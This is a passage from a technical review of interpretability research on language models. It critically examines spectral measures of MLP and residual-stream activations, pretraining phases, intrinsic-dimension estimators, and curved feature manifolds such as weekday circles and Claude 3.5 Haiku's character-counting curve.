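| 70M | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.45 ± 0.78 |
| 130M | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.60 ± 0.41 |
| 250M | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.41 ± 0.67 |

Effective rank grew almost in proportion to width, while the participation ratio grew more slowly. Since the participation ratio mostly reflects the largest eigenvalues, Jha and Reagen conclude that widening a layer mainly adds low-variance directions and the number of dominant directions soon levels off.

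The ± ranges are confidence intervals, and they are very wide. In the 70M and 250M models, the interval for the participation ratio runs from below 0 to above 1, so the data are compatible with both no growth and growth proportional to width. But the results for all three models are in the same direction, which gives the claim some support.

A more serious problem is that GPT-2 doesn't follow this pattern in *NerVE*. The next table compares it with the 250M model, since both have a residual stream of width 768. The figures are for the median layer.

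| MLP width | 250M Llama-style, effective rank | 250M Llama-style, participation ratio | GPT-2, participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 221 | 20 | 292 |
| 1,536 | 655 | 65 | 573 |
| 2,048 | 514 | 26 | 831 |
| 3,072 | 717 | 29 | 1,002 |
| 3,840 | 1,136 | 59 | 1,275 |
| 4,608 | 764 | 23 | 1,562 |
| 5,376 | 1,593 | 66 | 1,721 |
| 6,144 | 1,777 | 80 | 1,822 |

GPT-2's participation ratio increases by a factor of 6.2 as the width increases eightfold, which corresponds to a β of about 0.88. At the greatest width, it is 23 times higher than in the Llama-style model. The models differ in their MLP design, training data and length of training, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the gap. The position of LayerNorm also affects how the ratio changes with width. When Jha and Reagen moved LayerNorm from before each layer to after it in GPT-2, the ratio fell with width, from 95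 at the smallest to 71 at the largest.

They suggest that the benefit of extra width drops off beyond about 2.67d to 4d, close to what many models use, but their measurements are too irregular to support a cut-off. In the 250M model, the participation ratio falls by more than half between 2d and 2.67d, and both counts are highest at 8d. A designer would also need to know how much each increase in width lowers the loss, which the number of directions doesn't measure.

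The spectra were much clearer when training failed. With LayerNorm after each layer, the 250M model reached a perplexity of 27.10 at the smallest width but about 1,428 at 2.67d. Within a few thousand steps, one or two directions accounted for nearly all the variance. Normalising the MLP weights prevented the collapse and gave a perplexity of 25.08 at the same width. A developer would notice a failure this large from the loss, but the spectrum also shows which layers collapsed.

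### Middle layers of the residual stream

Skean and colleagues studied whole-layer representations, the vectors in the residual stream after each block. They used each layer's vectors as numerical summaries of texts and tested them on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. A layer near the middle usually gave the best results, beating the final layer by 2% to 16% on average. This held for both transformers and Mamba, a different architecture. The final layer is trained most directly to predict the next token, so it isn't surprising that its vectors are worse as general summaries.

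They connect this result with the compression valley, the drop in entropy in the middle layers. Across the layers of Pythia 410M, all the measures they tested were strongly associated with task performance. The three strongest were InfoNCE and DiME, which compare each text with slightly altered copies of itself, and curvature, which measures how sharply the vectors change direction from one token to the next. An ordinary spectrum doesn't record which texts are copies of each other or the order of the tokens, so none of the three is a simple summary of it.

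The test also compares layers within a single model. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors and similar scores, so they aren't independent examples, and any quantity that peaks or dips in the middle of the network would look like a good predictor. Skean and colleagues report distance correlation, which has no sign, so it doesn't show whether high or low entropy is better. *Does Representation Matter?* reports that layers of Llama 3 8B with lower entropy tended to do better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of −0.43.

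Skean and colleagues also computed the entropy after each step within a block. The output of the MLP layer showed only mild compression, and the sharp drop appeared after the block added that output to the residual stream. The valley is therefore not evidence that the MLP layers in the middle of the model write low-dimensional outputs. The result also fits the explanation that a huge first-token vector, already in the stream, dominates the entropy.

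### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues measured the effective rank of the final layer's vectors for the last token of each sequence, using saved pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 and of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. This again measures the whole representation. The loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, but effective rank fell, rose and then fell again.

In the first phase, while the learning rate was still rising, the vectors collapsed onto a few directions and the model produced repetitive text. In the second, effective rank grew two- to threefold. In the third, it fell again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. OLMo-2 7B deviated somewhat from this pattern, with further expansion and compression late in training.

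To find out what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared their predictions with those of a lookup. For each token, the lookup finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data, and counts what came next there. About 89% of the matches were at most five tokens long, so agreement with the lookup mainly shows that a model has learned short phrases. Agreement rose during the expansion and levelled off near its end. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both later phases, but accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions rose mostly during the compression.

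The same phases appeared in a tiny linear model trained with the same kind of loss as a language model. This required some tokens to be much more common than others, and the vectors to have fewer dimensions than there were tokens to predict. Language models also meet both conditions. When either condition was removed, effective rank kept growing and the compression never occurred.

In this tiny model, each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its current size. Proportional growth alone can't explain the compression, because if every value grew by the same percentage, the shares of variance and the effective rank would stay the same. The leading directions must grow by a larger percentage than the others. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model reuses its dominant directions when it learns to separate the rarer tokens.

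The tiny model shows that ordinary training can produce such phases, but not that the compression makes a language model better at recalling facts. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. Whether the phases appear also depends on what one measures. Li and colleagues measured the spread of the last tokens of different sequences. Skean and colleagues measured the spread of tokens within one prompt, and found that entropy in the middle layers of Pythia 410M fell steadily during training.

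### Why high variance doesn't mean importance

Li and colleagues also tested whether the directions with the most variance are the ones the model needs. They either removed the leading principal directions from the final vectors or kept only those directions, then measured accuracy on SciQ. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Unchanged | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 | Without the top 50 | Only the top 50 |
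|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 95.4% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

Removing the ten largest directions from OLMo-2 7B lowered its question-answering accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and removing the largest 50 did not lower it at all. Keeping only the largest ten made the model less accurate than guessing.

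Suppose, for example, that the final vector (h₁, h₂) has a variance of 100 in its first coordinate and 1 in its second. The unembedding column for answer A is (1, 1), and the column for answer B is (1, −1). The logits are then h₁ + h₂ for A and h₁ − h₂ for B, a difference of 2h₂. The first coordinate has 99% of the variance, but it adds the same amount to both logits, so it has no effect on the choice between A and B. If only that coordinate were kept, the two answers would tie.

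Variance measures how much a coordinate changes from one text to another, but the coordinate's effect on the output also depends on the later weights that multiply it.

Removing ten directions is a far smaller change than removing all but ten, so the two results don't show that every small direction matters. To establish their conclusion that the model needs the full spectrum, Li and colleagues would have to remove the smallest directions and see whether accuracy fell. SciQ also tests only the choice among four answers, so the leading directions could matter in other ways, for example in predicting how common the next word should be or whether the sentence should end. Measuring the loss on ordinary text would detect such effects.

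Li and colleagues take the result as a reason to use effective rank, which includes every direction, not just the largest ones. But effective rank weights each direction by its share of the variance, so if ten removable directions have most of the variance, they also largely determine the effective rank. The experiment is therefore evidence against reading effective rank as the number of directions a model needs.

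### Can a spectrum predict performance?

Jha and Reagen propose using the measures in *NerVE* to monitor training and to choose between designs. For monitoring, they correlated spectral entropy and the participation ratio with validation loss across the checkpoints of each GPT-2 run. Before the nonlinearity, every correlation was between −0.97 and −0.99.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because both quantities drift during training. The loss falls as a model trains, so anything that rises quickly at first and then levels off will have a strong negative correlation with it. If the loss at four checkpoints is 5, 4, 3.5 and 3.2, and the average length of the weight vectors is 10, 20, 25 and 28, the correlation is exactly −1, even if the lengths have nothing to do with how well the model predicts. A stronger test would be whether an unusually large rise in entropy between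 two checkpoints goes with an unusually large fall in loss.

Li and colleagues found the opposite relationship across checkpoints. Higher effective rank went with lower SciQ accuracy in six models, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. This doesn't contradict *NerVE*, which measured different vectors and a different kind of performance. The amount of training may also explain part of the difference. Jha and Reagen trained their GPT-2 on about 2 billion tokens, while OLMo-2 7B's run covered about 4 trillion, so the shorter runs may never have reached the compression phase.

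Jha and Reagen's second test is stronger because it compares finished models. For each type of model, they trained eight versions with different MLP widths and correlated the final spectral measures with perplexity.

| Type of GPT-2 model | Entropy before | Entropy after | Participation ratio before | Participation ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | −0.99 | −1.00 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| ReLU | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.98 | −0.97 |
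| GeGLU (gated) | −0.95 | −0.57 | −0.97 | −0.94 |
| SwiGLU (gated) | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.97 | −0.89 |
| GELU, no LayerNorm | −0.82 | −0.92 | −0.93 | −0.99 |
| ReLU, no LayerNorm | 0.03 | −0.99 | −0.55 | −0.94 |

Most of the correlations are strong. Jha and Reagen mention one exception: in ReLU-type models without LayerNorm, the measures taken before the nonlinearity no longer correlate well. Entropy after the nonlinearity is also a poor predictor in the GeGLU models, with a correlation of −0.57. This matters because most current models have gated MLP layers.

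Comparing layers of different widths is a further problem, because a wider layer has more parameters, which tends to lower perplexity, and also has room for more directions. In GPT-2 with GELU, the median participation ratio was between 30% and 41% of the width at every width tested, so it adds little information beyond the width itself. A measure is useful for choosing a design only if it distinguishes between models of the same size.

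*NerVE* compares models with LayerNorm in different positions. In GPT-2, placing it before each layer gave about four times the participation ratio of placing it after, and a lower perplexity (2.714 against 2.830). In a 70M Llama-style model, placing it after gave the lower perplexity (33.6 against 34.2). Jha and Reagen find a spectral explanation for each ranking, but they point to different layers each time (layers 7 and 8 in the 70M model, layer 10 in the 130M model and layers 7 to 16 in the 250M model). Choosing the layers in advance would make the explanation falsifiable.

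The post-activation results are also sensitive to the number of tokens used. In GPT-2, the correlation across checkpoints between loss and the post-activation participation ratio was −0.94 with all the tokens in a batch, −0.24 with half of them and 0.05 with a quarter. The pre-activation correlations hardly changed.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested prediction more thoroughly. They trained 108 OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, varying the amount of data, the batch size (how much text each update uses), the learning rate and the weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero during training). They measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix and of the final layer's last-token vectors.

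The rank of the unembedding matrix had a correlation of −0.70 with loss, and the rank of the final vectors had a correlation of 0.77, so a higher rank went with better predictions in the first case and worse predictions in the second. Kulkarni and colleagues then used a linear fit to subtract the part of the loss predictable from model size and number of training tokens. The correlations with the remaining loss were −0.21 for the unembedding matrix and −0.008 for the final vectors, so differences in size and data accounted for almost all of the final vectors' correlation with loss.

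Training settings explain much of the variation in the unembedding matrix's effective rank. Larger batches raised the rank, but the loss improved only up to a certain batch size and then got worse. Weaker weight decay lowered the rank, yet the smallest models predicted best with weak weight decay. A developer who selected models for high effective rank could therefore choose the wrong batch size and weight decay.

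Kulkarni and colleagues also re-examined a case in which low rank seemed to do harm. Pythia 14M's performance gets worse near the end of pretraining, just as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix drops sharply. They trained a model with the same configuration except for the arrangement of its attention layers, and neither the decline in performance nor the drop in rank appeared. When they trained the new model with less data and smaller batches, its rank fell a long way, but its loss didn't get worse. Low rank was therefore not enough to cause the decline.

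Effective rank was more useful for identifying which models would lose the most performance when their weights were stored at lower precision. Kulkarni and colleagues found that these were the models whose unembedding matrix had collapsed most severely, even if those models had predicted well beforehand. They recommend using spectral measures to diagnose training, comparing only models trained with matched settings, and testing performance directly.

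Their study doesn't refute *NerVE*, because they didn't measure hidden activations in MLP layers, but it does show that *NerVE* lacks a test. Jha and Reagen could train many models of one size with different batch sizes and weight decay, and check whether the MLP spectra predict loss once those settings are known.

The evidence for large models is even thinner. Li and colleagues tracked the final vectors of models with up to 12 billion parameters, but the largest model in either of Jha and Reagen's MLP studies has 1.3 billion. In that model, mixing the two LayerNorm positions made training fail after 7,000 steps, and the final perplexity was 1,457, against 21.2 for the stable version. The spectra of the two versions differed clearly, but because one version had failed, the comparison does not show whether a spectrum could rank two large models that both work.

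## Finding curved feature manifolds and testing whether the model uses them

Spectral measures count straight directions, so they overstate the complexity of curved manifolds. For example, a ring of evenly spaced points has an effective rank of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates any point on it.

The gap can be much larger. Consider the closed curve whose point at angle θ is

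(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 50θ, sin 50θ)

If θ is spread evenly, all 100 coordinates have the same variance and no two are correlated. The effective rank and the participation ratio are both 100, even though θ alone determines the position of every point. A layer with an effective rank of 100 could therefore represent 100 unrelated features or one feature that varies smoothly.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

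Most estimators of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring points. The best known is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). It uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

In d dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. Suppose the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, so

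P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d)

The probability density of the ratio is therefore dμ^(−d−1). If we treat the ratios from N points as independent, their log-likelihood is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln(r₂/r₁). Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives

d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

Three points with ratios 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 have logarithms of 0.182, 0.405 and 0.693, which sum to 1.281, so the estimated dimension is 3 / 1.281, or about 2.3. Ratios close to 1 imply a high dimension, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface, so a point's two nearest neighbours tend to be about equally far away.

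Facco and colleagues instead fit d as the slope of a straight line, after discarding the largest tenth of the ratios. They estimated d as 2.01 from 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. Discarding the largest ratios matters when the data has extreme values. On a heavy-tailed 20-dimensional dataset, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest ones.

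Noise is harder to handle. When they added slight noise in 20 directions to points on a plane, the estimate was 2 with about 1,000 points but rose as they added more points. Extra points bring neighbours closer together, until the noise accounts for most of the distance between them. Unlike with a spectrum, a larger sample is therefore not automatically better. The usual check is to repeat the estimate at several scales and look for a range where it is stable. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (GRIDE), extended TwoNN to more distant neighbours. GRIDE typically compares the distances to the k-th and 2k-th neighbours, so changing k changes the scale without discarding data.

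### Intrinsic dimension across the layers

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) applied TwoNN to transformers trained on proteins and images. In three protein models of increasing size, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose to about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers, fell to between 5 and 7, and rose again near the end. In the image models, it peaked at 25 to 32 and then fell to about 22. Vectors from the low point after the first peak were the most useful for classifying images and finding related proteins.

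Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the residual-stream vectors for the last token in 20-token passages. The estimates were in the tens, although the stream has 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, a peak in intrinsic dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it came later. The peak shrank greatly when they shuffled the words, and it grew during the training of Pythia.

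The two groups disagree about what the peak means. Valeriani and colleagues found the most meaningful vectors after the peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that simple classifiers for grammar and meaning start to do fairly well during it. Two later papers question whether the estimates can support either interpretation.

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows that the estimate of intrinsic dimension depends on how many different final words the dataset contains. In Qwen3-8B, passages ending in nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than passages ending in prepositions, but the order reversed when both sets had 25 different final words with 400 passages each.

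The estimate depends on how many passages share each final word, because vectors for the same word tend to cluster. With 10,000 passages and n different final words, each word has 10,000/n passages. If this is more than k, the number of neighbours GRIDE uses, all of a point's neighbours can share its final word, and the estimate measures how one word varies with context. If it is much less than k, the neighbours must include other words, and the estimate reflects the variety of the vocabulary. The change begins at n = 10,000/k, or about 78 words for k = 128. The original comparison had over 2,600 nouns but only about 43 prepositions, so it compared the variety of nouns with how single prepositions vary with context.

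This is a serious problem for comparisons between datasets, but it doesn't explain the shuffling result. Shuffling a corpus keeps its word frequencies, so both versions should have a similar number of different final words.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) makes a more basic objection, arguing that estimates of intrinsic dimension are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension. Nearly every operation in a neural network is Lipschitz, meaning that it can stretch the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. The paper proves that such a map can't raise the intrinsic dimension of its input. The true dimension therefore can't rise from layer to layer, even though the estimates rise.

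The theorem is useful for an MLP layer. The nonlinearity can raise the participation ratio by bending a flat cloud of points into new directions, but it can't give the points an extra independent coordinate. The theorem applies less directly to the last-token vectors in a language model, because attention brings in information from other positions and can add dimensions that those vectors lacked one layer earlier.

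Schulte and Rügamer separately argue that the exact dimension of a language model's representations is zero at every layer, because the model can receive only countably many token sequences and a countable set of points has dimension zero. This is correct, but it mostly shows that exact dimension is the wrong quantity to measure. Suppose we scatter 1,000 points over a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. Neighbours are much further apart than the strip is wide, so TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1. Stretching the width 10,000 times turns the strip into a square and raises the estimate to about 2, although the surface was two-dimensional all along. The rise reflects a real change, because the second direction now matters at the scale of the data.

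Their measurements support this more modest interpretation. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, spectral entropy rose and fell with depth in nearly the same way as the intrinsic-dimension estimates, so estimating the intrinsic dimension of a whole layer may add little to measuring its spectral entropy. Neither measure can identify a particular curved feature.

### Searching for a particular curve

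A researcher who already suspects that the model represents a particular variable can average the activation vectors for each value of the variable, project the averages onto their first few principal directions, and check whether the values appear in order. This method can't discover a variable that nobody thought of.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for a broader search. Each SAE feature is a single straight direction, so an SAE needs several features with similar directions to cover a curve. The researchers grouped features whose directions had high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and projected the results onto pairs of principal directions. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each set arranged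 in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, an open model, they found circles for days and months.

A group of directions isn't necessarily one feature, so Engels and colleagues define when a multidimensional feature is irreducible. It is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two parts a and b that meet either of these conditions:

1. The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
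2. The data are a mixture of two sets that don't overlap, and b is constant on one of them. Different breeds of dog, each with its own direction, would fit this.

Points spread evenly around a circle meet neither condition. Knowing one coordinate restricts the other to at most two values, however we rotate the axes, and no straight line contains more than a negligible share of the points. Seven exact points, one for each day of the week, would fail the strict test, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues therefore score how close a cloud of points comes to meeting each condition. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the circles for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

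### How principal components draw arcs

A smooth curve in a plot of principal directions is weaker evidence of a curved feature manifold than it appears, because the curve can arise when the only structure is that neighbouring values have similar vectors. For example, suppose there are 150 vectors, one for each value of a variable, and each equals the previous vector plus a step of fixed length perpendicular to all earlier steps. The path through these vectors never bends back, but its plot still shows a smooth curve.

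We can work out its principal components exactly. If t is the position of a vector in the list, from 1 to n, its coordinate along the k-th principal direction is proportional to

cos(πk(t − ½)/n)

The first component is half a cosine wave, the second is a full wave, and so on. Because cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, and adding the third makes the curve twist. The k-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to 1/k², so the first two directions account for 76% of the variance and the first six for 91%. A researcher could easily mistake this path for a low-dimensional curve, although it uses 149 orthogonal directions equally.

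Cyclic variables produce circles for a similar reason. If the similarity between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the principal components are sine and cosine waves around the year. The sine and cosine that complete one cycle per year place the months on a circle, and this pair usually has the most variance when neighbouring months are the most similar.

Seven points placed at random around a centre have a 1 in 360 chance of being in weekday order, in either direction, and twelve have about a 1 in 20 million chance of being in month order. The order of the months circle is therefore not a coincidence, even after a search through thousands of plots. But it shows only that the model gives neighbouring months similar vectors, which could reflect how often they appear together in text.

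### Intervening on the weekday circle

To test whether models compute with these circles, Engels and colleagues used 49 prompts about days of the week, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months.

| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would average 7 correct answers for days and 12 for months. GPT-2 has circles for both but apparently can't use them for this task, so a clear circle isn't evidence that the model computes with it.

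In the other two models, they changed the day by moving its vector around the circle. They took the residual-stream vector at the word "Monday", reduced it to its first five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these components to a unit circle with the days equally spaced. They then moved the point to another day's position and replaced the part of the vector outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

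They also placed the point at many other angles and distances from the centre. In Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the model uses a position on a circle to determine the day.

The researchers had fitted the circle using the correct labels, so they repeated the test with the plane the SAE had found. At layer 8 of Mistral, this raised the new answer's logit to 2.01 above the original answer's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. When they applied both layer 8 circles at layer 6, the SAE circle still put the new answer's logit 2.32 above the original's, while the fitted circle had almost no effect. Apparently, the SAE had found a plane that the model uses across layers, whereas the fitted circle partly depended on details of layer 8.

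Averaging out everything except the circle shows that the circle can be sufficient for choosing the answer. It doesn't show that the circle is necessary, because the model might also store the day in another form that the experiment removed.

### When distance along a curve means something

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of what distances on such a curve represent. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as the dates of the year and the number of days between them. In their theory, the model represents each value as a unit vector scaled by how strongly the feature is present.

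The theory assumes that values and unit vectors match one to one and continuously, so a cyclic feature must form a closed loop and a timeline an open curve. It also assumes that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their vectors is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance s² between the values.

The main result then takes two lines. For two unit vectors u and v,

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) = 2 − 2g(s²) ≈ −2g′(0)s²

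A short step of size s in the feature is therefore a step of length √(−2g′(0)) × s on the curve. Distance along the curve is the sum of many such steps, so it is proportional to distance in the feature, however much the curve bends.

For example, if the months lie on a unit circle, neighbouring months are 0.52 apart along the arc, and January and July are 3.14 apart, six times as far. In a straight line, January and July are 2 apart, which is less than four times the distance between neighbours. Cosine similarity can therefore mislead for distant values, so it is better to measure their separation by path length along the curve.

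Modell and colleagues tested this on three features. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, path length had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days apart. Colours fitted a circle of hues less well. The years in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order along their curve, but the distances between them were not proportional to the number of years separating them. The fit became good (0.99) only when they measured the gap between two years as the difference in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the gap between 1998 and 1999 is almost six times the gap between 1900 and 1901.

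It makes sense for a model to separate recent years more finely, since people write about them more. But the theory can fit any smooth curve if we define the distance between two values as the length of curve between them, so it makes a testable prediction only if the researcher chooses the distance beforehand. The researchers also estimate path length by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, and one wrong link across a bend can make the estimate much too short.

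The theory also suggests why a model would bend a one-dimensional feature. In a plain ReLU layer, a neuron's pre-activation is a dot product plus a bias, so if the seven days of the week lay along a straight line, a neuron that fired on Wednesday would also fire on every day to one side of it. On a circle, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. A neuron whose read vector points at Wednesday, with a bias of −0.7, activates at 0.3 on Wednesday and zero on every other day.

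Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, makes the much broader claim that all of a layer's vectors lie on one smooth surface of low dimension. He measures distance on it by how much a movement changes the next-token probabilities. At the final layer this uses the matrix

G = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where W has one row per token and p lists the probabilities. In the earlier example with two answers, whose unembedding vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), equal probabilities give a G with a single nonzero entry, for the second coordinate. Moving along the first coordinate has length zero because it affects both answers equally. This is a sensible way to discount variation that the output ignores, though earlier layers would need a version that includes the effect of all the later ones.

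The evidence for the single surface is weaker. Mabrok predicts that the share of vectors with no clear favourite token should grow in proportion to the margin used to define "clear", and finds this in six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. But we would expect the same proportional growth for small margins in almost any continuous cloud of points, including one that fills every dimension.

### Counting characters in a line

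*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a model using a curve. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width, such as old emails and source code. To predict where a line will end, a model must compute, from tokens alone, how many characters are already on the line, how many fit and how long the next word is.

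Researchers rewrapped ordinary prose to line widths from 15 to 150 characters, then averaged the residual-stream vectors after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal directions accounted for 95% of their variance. Ten features from a learned dictionary covered the same curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts.

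The similarities between averages are better evidence than the 95% figure, since the path with no bends in the earlier example reaches 91%. Along that path, similarity turns negative as the values get further apart and stays negative. In Haiku, it turns negative and then positive again, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They show that ringing arises when many values, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions. Projecting vectors onto a few principal directions can create the same pattern, so a researcher should compute the similarities before projecting.

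The model then uses the curve in three steps.

**Comparing the count with the line width.** At each line break, the model represents the width of the line just completed on a second curve. An attention head scores a pair of positions by the dot product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the earlier one. Certain heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine similarity between matching counts and widths is at most about 0.25 before the rotation, but afterwards the similarity between each count and the slightly larger width is nearly 1. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full.

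A simplified version places counts and widths on circles, with each character adding the same angle φ. If the head rotates the count by e characters, its score for count i and width k is cos((k − i − e)φ), which is highest when e characters remain. If counts and widths lay on straight lines instead, the score would be proportional to i × k, which keeps rising as the line of text gets longer and has no peak near the boundary.

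A single boundary head can't measure precisely how many characters remain. The first head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads use different offsets, and the heads' outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions on which 5 and 17 are far apart.

**Deciding whether the next word fits.** The model's late layers represent the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word along nearly orthogonal directions. The word fits if its length is no more than the number of characters remaining, so a flat boundary separates cases where it fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

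In the researchers' example, a line has reached 42 characters in a document with lines about 50 characters wide. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs nine characters including the space, so the model predicts a line break. If the next word were "tin", it would fit.

### What the MLP layers contribute to the count

Attention builds most of the counting curve. The output of each important head in the first layer lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of these outputs is curved. Five of these heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The heads roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens.

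Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affects the count four times as much as the MLP layers do, so they left the MLP layers out of this part of the analysis. If those were the only two influences, the MLP layers would account for about a fifth of the total effect, which is small but could still matter for precision.

An MLP layer is better suited to the final decision. A neuron whose read vectors are perpendicular to the flat boundary could respond only when the next word is too long. The researchers found learned features with this behaviour but didn't trace them to individual neurons. The research on the best-understood manifold in a language model is therefore mainly about attention and the residual stream, and it doesn't show how MLP neurons read or reshape such a curve.

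### Telling a used curve from a visible one

One test is to remove the subspace that contains the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues set the six counting directions to zero in one early layer, the loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed random subspaces of the same size. A rise in loss everywhere would suggest that the subspace also contained unrelated features, which is a risk when features are in superposition.

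Removal shows that the model needs something in the subspace, but not that position along the curve has the meaning we think it has. To test that, a researcher can change the value and check that the output changes to match:

new activation = old activation − average for the old value + average for the new value

Gurnee and colleagues changed the apparent count at the last two tokens of the "aluminum" example, in three neighbouring early layers. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, and changing only the six-dimensional part was enough. Changing a curve that merely accompanied the real count would not have had this effect.

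They also used their account to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks positions in files that record code changes. Inserting it in ordinary text drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive strings tended to be code symbols, and strings that drew more attention away from the line break disrupted the prediction more. This result strongly supports their account, because the curve alone would not have suggested that "@@" matters.

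Another test moves an activation between two points, first along the curve and then in a straight line. On a circle of months, the arc from January to July passes through April or October at its midpoint, but the straight line passes through the centre, which doesn't correspond to any month. If the model uses the angle, moving along the arc should produce the months in order, while moving along the line should make the answer less certain and then switch it. Adding a fixed steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, so it should work for neighbouring values but may fail for distant ones.

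### Curves and sparse directions

These results contradict the idea that every feature is a single direction, but not the broader idea that each activation is a sum of a few features. Engels et al. and Modell et al. both treat activations as sums of features and allow each feature to have several dimensions.

In the counting study, the dictionary features and the curve are both workable descriptions. The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks where one feature gives way to the next. An intervention that moves the count from 42 to 60 is equally one that turns one feature down and another up. The curve is a shorter description, since one number replaces ten activations, and it makes the rotation in the boundary heads easy to see. But the researchers made little progress when they first tried without the features, and they found the curve only because they could use the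 features as a guide to what to look for.

A curve could also explain some feature splitting. Modell and colleagues conjecture that SAEs cover a manifold with many directions, and that a larger dictionary covers it more finely. The counting study only partly supports this. Dictionaries of three sizes divided the range of counts in much the same way, though some features split by line width.

It is also unclear whether the weekday circle is continuous or just seven points in a ring. Engels and colleagues found that the vectors for phrases such as "very late on Monday" are shifted towards Tuesday, which suggests that the positions between days have a meaning. But they only plotted these vectors. A better test would be to move an activation to such a position and check whether the model treats the time as late on Monday.

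Nobody knows how common curved features are. The clear examples are mostly dates, colours and counts, which have an obvious order that researchers can check. Engels and colleagues say they don't know why their search found so few. Most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may miss them, or there may not be many. Emotions or writing styles could vary continuously, but without an agreed scale it is hard to tell a curve in the model from one produced by the plotting method.

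## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

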